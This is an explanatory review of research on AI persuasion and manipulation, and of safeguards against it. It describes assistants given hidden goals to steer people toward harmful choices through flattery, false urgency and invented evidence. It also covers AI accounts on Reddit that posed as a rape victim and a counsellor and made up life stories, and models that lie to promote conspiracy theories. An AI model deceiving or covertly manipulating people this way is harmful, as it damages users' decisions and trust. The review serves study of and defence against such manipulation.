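*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested assistants with hidden goals on 233 people. About half made three financial decisions (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and an online clothes shop). The others made three emotional ones (how to deal with a poor self-image, a quarrel with a friend and a difficult boss). Each decision had four options, one that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. For the fitness tracker, the best option cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews. One harmful option cost $130, had no reviews and was only available to pre-order.

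Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, exchanged at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants:

- The neutral assistant had instructions to help the person find the most suitable option.
- The manipulative assistant had instructions to steer the person subtly away from the best option while appearing neutral. It would earn 100 points if the person ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.
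- The strategy-enhanced assistant had the same hidden goal and a list of eleven manipulative strategies, including flattery, guilt trips, false urgency and made-up evidence.

All three also received the participant's scores on a short personality test. The table shows how often people's top choice changed for the worse or for the better:

| Decisions | Assistant | Changed for the worse | Changed for the better |
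| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Strategy-enhanced | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The manipulative and strategy-enhanced assistants both did much more damage than the neutral one. Most people still found them helpful, including 87 per cent of those who discussed financial decisions with the manipulative assistant. In that group, 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29 per cent of those who discussed financial decisions with the strategy-enhanced assistant. If any of these people noticed the steering at the time and still followed it, they are further counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden.

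These assistants are clear cases of manipulation by almost any definition. Each had a hidden, harmful goal and had to write out its reasoning before every reply, which comes close to what Carroll and colleagues mean by intent. The experiment therefore shows that a model can manipulate people when told to, but not how often models do so unprompted or how much they could achieve with true statements alone.

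The results also have limits. Participants were choosing for an invented person and had nothing to lose. The researchers used only one model and measured participants' preferences immediately afterwards. A change "for the worse" includes switching from one harmful option to another, and some of the emotional options the researchers classed as harmful, such as taking a break from a friendship, may be sensible for some people. Every group had an assistant, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by the manipulative assistants with any good the neutral one did.

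### Does a hidden goal need psychological strategies?

The list of strategies barely affected how often people changed for the worse. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also cites evidence that agents with hidden incentives can change people's beliefs, at least briefly, in everyday advice conversations.

However, the assistant without the list had a hidden goal and was also told to steer people subtly, appear neutral, and make them feel they had reached the conclusion themselves. GPT-4o had no doubt learned about flattery and false urgency from its training text, so it may have used such tactics without a list. The comparison shows that adding named strategies to these instructions made little difference, not that the strategies themselves have no effect.

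The groups were also small, with 37 to 41 people in each. For the financial decisions, the data are compatible with the list making harmful changes about 10 percentage points more common, or reducing them by somewhat more than 10 points. The strategy-enhanced assistant raised people's ratings of its target option more in the financial decisions and less in the emotional ones, but neither difference was significant.

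The strategy-enhanced assistant seldom used the tactics that most resemble the classic determinants. Urgency, the closest to scarcity, appeared in 3.0 per cent of its replies about financial decisions and 0.3 per cent of those about emotional ones. Made-up evidence, including false claims about what experts or other people think, appeared in 3.9 and 1.9 per cent respectively. The assistant most often associated the target option with pleasant feelings, in 30 per cent of financial replies and 46 per cent of emotional ones. It also often diverted attention from an option's drawbacks (23 and 14 per cent), which doesn't require saying anything false.

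## How large is the risk outside experiments, and what reduces it?

Language models probably change far fewer political opinions in ordinary life than in experiments, because few people sit through a long argument unless they are paid to take part in a study. That limit matters less for scams, companion apps and advertising, where a persuader may need only a few victims or already has the user's attention. Labelling a chatbot as AI hardly reduces its effect. Telling people what it is trying to do cut its effect on political opinions by about half in one large experiment. Instructing a model to be accurate removes most false claims, but the model can still mislead by selecting which true ones to present.

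### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. In this preregistered experiment, 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

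Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The small average could mean that the secret arguments were weak or that the chatbot seldom had a chance to use them. Suppose only one participant in ten discussed the policy with the chatbot, and the secret argument then worked as well as an open one. The average effect would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. In that case, a company could get a much larger effect just by having its chatbot raise the subject. If every participant discussed the policy, the secret arguments must have been about a tenth as effective as the open conversation.

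The 0.034 estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, its margin of error would be up to roughly 0.09 either way (less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers), so the true effect could be zero or as much as a third of the open conversation's. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its 0.36 may include a good deal of change that would soon have faded.

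Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a persuader who has to wait for one subject to come up. The experiment provides less evidence about a chatbot that slants its answers on hundreds of subjects, or one that decides which news to mention.

### Reaching people is harder than persuading them

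A persuader's total effect depends on how many people listen as well as on how persuasive the message is:

people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters, 1.7 per cent of them reply, and it persuades 10 per cent of those who reply, or 1,700 people. A plain advertisement that 60 per cent of the voters notice would persuade 1,800 people if it won over only 0.3 per cent of those who noticed it. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would bring its total to 3,400, whereas getting a third of the voters to reply would bring it to about 33,000. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticizes research for concentrating on the effect per person and neglecting how many people a message reaches.

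*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections as evidence that AI persuasion has had little effect outside experiments. Of the voters the campaign targeted, 1.7 per cent replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people out of every 100,000 targeted.

Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, but they lost badly and did worse than their polls had suggested. However, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an advertisement made with AI is very different from a chatbot that answers objections. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence reached a sizeable real audience. But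 these were operations OpenAI had caught, and a more successful one might have been better hidden.

Cost estimates also suggest that chatbots are only a modest improvement on older methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Those figures include the cost of getting people to take part, which a better model doesn't reduce. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the real-world effects as uncertain, because the most persuasive conversations in the institute's research were long and full of information, and people may not choose to have them.

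Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, weighs the laboratory results against the lack of visible effects outside the lab and guesses that AI's ability to persuade, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. This is a personal judgement, but it shows that someone can accept Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that their models beat expert persuaders and still doubt that it carries over to ordinary life.

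People can still be persuaded when the stakes are real. Tadepalli describes an experiment in which models talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and had effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The difficulty is getting people into the conversation. This is a serious obstacle for a campaign that texts strangers, but much less of one for a company whose chatbot people already consult every day.

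### Scams, companions and advertising

A scam can succeed even if very few people fall for it. Suppose a swindler's chatbot contacts a million people, 1.7 per cent reply, and one in 200 of those loses £2,000. The swindler takes £170,000 from 85 victims, fewer than one in 10,000 of the people contacted. An experiment that measured the average effect on a few thousand participants would be unlikely to detect an effect this small.

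Scams also aim to change what people do, which may require different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with models made people more than 10 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The effects on behaviour were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. Instructing models to give information had relatively larger effects on attitudes, but not on behaviour. So a model that performs poorly in tests of political argument could still be good at getting people to act. But signing a petition costs nothing, so these results don't show that a model could persuade people to hand over their savings.

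Companion apps already have their users' attention, and they can try to keep it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which emotional appeals as people said goodbye prolonged their use of AI companions. This gives a persuader more time, but Kalla's participants used a chatbot for eight weeks and barely changed their views. Time with a chatbot matters only if the chatbot uses it to persuade. A company that sells subscriptions to a companion app has a reason to have the chatbot persuade users to renew.

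The evidence for advertising is more direct. In the experiments on sponsored products in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, about 61 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product after talking to a model that was free to promote it. When the researchers told the model to hide its persuasive intent, the figure was 40.7 per cent. Hiding the intent reduced those choices by about a third, a much smaller effect than the tenfold gap between secret and open persuasion in Kalla's experiment. One likely reason is that the shopping conversations were always about products, so the model could promote one at any point.

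The shoppers valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion did. Perhaps the sponsored products were just as good, in which case the model did little harm. But customers may also defend a choice they were talked into, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the model served their interests.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

The best-known test of AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part was on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Tan and colleagues had studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from more than 30 accounts without disclosing the use of AI. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post. Another model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a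 random delay to make the account look human.

The system had three versions. One wrote generic replies. Another tailored them to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the poster's earlier comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on past replies that had changed someone's mind. At least some of the models also had instructions to disregard ethical concerns.

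The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the public in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers' draft paper was withdrawn from circulation.

According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than 98 per cent of the forum's users. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate similar arguments by GPT-4o, and they rated them more persuasive than about 78 per cent of human ones. The difference doesn't show that models are more persuasive in real debate. The Reddit system chose the best of sixteen replies and could lie about who was writing them, and contractors' ratings don't measure changes of mind. Posters on the forum have also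 asked for counter-arguments, unlike most people who meet a persuader online.

Linch finds the accounts' lies more informative than their percentile. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People who want to use AI persuasion for harm won't follow a university's ethics rules either, so in this respect the experiment was more realistic than experiments with consenting participants.

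After Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model, Llama 3.3, label all 1,532 of them:

| Feature | Share of comments |
| --- | --- |
| Any use of identity | 67.2% |
| Refers to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Cites an outside authority, such as a law or a research report | 74.8% |
| Claims personal experience | 64.7% |
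| Appeals to social expectations | 15.5% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93.3% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |
| Uses a vivid case as evidence of how common something is | 43.8% |
| Draws a general conclusion from a few cases | 20.4% |

Among the determinants on Duerr and Gloor's list, appeals to authority and single cases used as evidence were common. Appeals to social expectations, the closest item to social proof, were fairly rare. The claims of personal experience were made up, and an accuracy check limited to public facts would miss them.

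The figure of 46.1 per cent probably overstates how often the models tailored their replies, because the label for referring to the other person's identity also covered comments that only mentioned a group, such as "teenagers" or "American tourists". Two people checked 400 of the labels for biased reasoning and mostly agreed with them, but Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same sample to improve the labelling model's instructions, so that model may be less accurate on the rest.

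Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis describes what the models wrote, but it doesn't show what changed anyone's mind, because it doesn't compare successful comments with failed ones. It also couldn't compare the three versions of the system, because the released data don't show which version wrote which comment. They say the models relied on outside authority far more than human commenters do, but they took the human figures from earlier research on the forum, not from replies to the same posts. The accounts might have persuaded people by citing research, by inventing a life story, or because the system had sixteen attempts at every reply.

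### Labelling the chatbot and revealing its intent

The obvious remedy for covert persuasion is to make the persuader say that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, GPT-5.6, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The researchers used 60 policies on which earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive. They told the model to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

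| What participants saw | Change in support (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the data rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98 or 99 per cent of people in every group already knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so they learned nothing new from it. A label might be more useful on a Reddit comment, where readers expect a person. Even then it could backfire if, as Tomaino found, people argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine.

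Revealing the chatbot's aim cut its effect by about half. The disclosure quoted the model's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the use of facts to persuade, and the order to conceal this goal. People who read it argued back more and thought less of both the chatbot and the campaign. This fits Friestad and Wright's account of how people respond once they recognize a tactic. Estimates that pool information across all 60 policies show a reduction on every one.

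The statement had several parts, so the experiment can't show which mattered. I suspect that learning about the order to conceal the goal caused much of the effect, and an honest campaign would have no such order to reveal.

People in the experiment also had to stay for at least two exchanges, but outside the experiment they could leave as soon as they saw the statement. Readers who see such statements every day may stop noticing them.

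Disclosure has had less effect in other settings. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The estimated change was a 1.8-point reduction in the effect, but the plausible range ran from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase, so a large reduction isn't ruled out. In the shopping experiments, a "Sponsored" label and a briefing that the model would promote some products lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored product from about 61 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shoppers may already expect a seller to promote things, so they may have learned little from the disclosure.

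Any statement of intent also depends on the persuader being honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these statements to be binding and open to audit, which would help with registered campaigns but not with scammers.

### A short warning before the conversation

People can be given a general warning without the persuader's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences before they talked to a model, explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

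In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1 per cent (confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

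The estimate of "about half" is less certain than that interval suggests. The general warning's effect in the second experiment was borderline significant (p = .053). When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, with an interval from 0.73 to 3.40. The warning very probably helps, but it is hard to say by how much.

People's trust in AI in general did not fall significantly after the warning. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because every model in these experiments was trying to persuade them. A warning would do some harm if it made people equally resistant to a model correcting a false belief. The warning also appeared just before the conversation, so it isn't clear whether a school lesson or a notice read months earlier would work as well. *Whale You Go Green?*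 (2026) cites other research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning.

### Instructing the model to be accurate

The other approach is to change what the model writes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

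When an ordinary version of GPT-4o was allowed to lie, its arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100, and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.9. The truth had no significant advantage. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards was about as effective in both directions, so the safeguards made little difference.

The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In conversations promoting a conspiracy, the share of false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguments against conspiracies still lowered belief by 11.0 points, not significantly different from before. This simple instruction therefore made the model more effective at arguing against conspiracies than for them.

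Part of the improvement came from the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy as instructed, often because it began to present the facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64 per cent of what it had been, or roughly 7.6 points.

It seems to have done this much as the heat-pump assistant does, by choosing true facts that support one side, and also by placing true claims together so that they seem connected. In the experiments without the accuracy instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracies raised belief by about 11 points.

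Corrections worked well when there were false claims to rebut. After the ordinary GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims lowered belief in the theory by 15.4 points, to below its level before the first conversation. But this correction came immediately, from a system that had access to what the first one had said. Someone misled by a selection of true facts would instead need to hear the facts that were left out.

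An accuracy instruction also doesn't protect against a persuader who can delete it, so developers would have to build the constraint into the model. Costello and colleagues' last experiment shows this is possible but not standard. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy even when told to promote it, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. Anyone with the skill can still train such a constraint out of an open model.

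### What each safeguard leaves untouched

| Safeguard | What it can weaken | What it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI label | A false claim to be human | Every determinant in the text |
| Statement of intent | Trust in the persuader, and so the force of one-sided evidence | The wording, and any tactic that works on people who recognize it |
| General warning | Confident wording and one-sided evidence, if the reader remembers it | Appeals that don't depend on trusting the model, such as a real deadline |
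| Accuracy instruction | False scarcity, invented statistics about other people, made-up examples | True but unusual examples, moral appeals, echoing the reader's words, selection of facts |

Nobody has tested these safeguards on each determinant separately, so the table is inferred from how each safeguard works. If this inference is right, an accuracy instruction and a statement of intent would complement each other. The instruction would reduce false claims that readers can't detect, and the statement would give readers a reason to ask what the model has left out. For example, the heat-pump assistant that mentions five true advantages and no drawbacks would pass an accuracy check, but few homeowners would accept its advice without question after reading about its commission.

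### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative AI systems if they meet all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
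3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way. Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

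Because the wording is "objective or effect", an effect is enough, which avoids part of the dispute about whether a machine can have intentions. But the conditions are demanding in other ways. A chatbot that tricks a pensioner into emptying a savings account would probably meet them, but one that shifts opinion on a tax by one point probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to identify a decision that someone would not otherwise have taken, or the significant harm that followed. A true but one-sided selection of facts is a harder case because it depends on whether the selection counts as deceptive.

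Article 50, in force since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This kind of label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest that lawmakers borrow from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots but requires advertisements to name their sponsor and explain how personal data was used to choose their audience. Jaidka and Ahmed also consider disclosure insufficient, and call for independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

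The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies building the most capable models must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This category covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, especially over several turns of conversation and when people can't detect the influence. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce such risks either way.

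### How laboratories test for manipulation

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers to track. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes experiments on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. The model's articles were no more persuasive overall than professional writers' articles, though they did better in three of twelve cases. Its spoken conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person, and that effect had almost disappeared a week later. Given the 2026 results, these figures are mainly of historical interest.

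In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for before releasing a model. It said it would instead deal with the problem through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI is still committed to assessing manipulation because it signed the European code.

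Tests with human participants are slow and expensive, so some developers and researchers use a second model in place of the person. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models tried to change the vote of a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. Such tests are a cheap way to compare models, but they aren't evidence that people would change their votes as readily as o4-mini did.

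*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, by the research organization FAR.AI, rejects such simulations as unrealistic and instead measures whether a model tries to persuade at all when someone asks it to promote something harmful. Attempts are easy to observe, and even one that seems to fail may create doubt or persuade a more vulnerable person. When Costello and colleagues used this kind of test to check their models, GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy in 97 per cent of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21 per cent. But the test measures open attempts at persuasion, so it could miss a model that merely leaves out the facts on one side.
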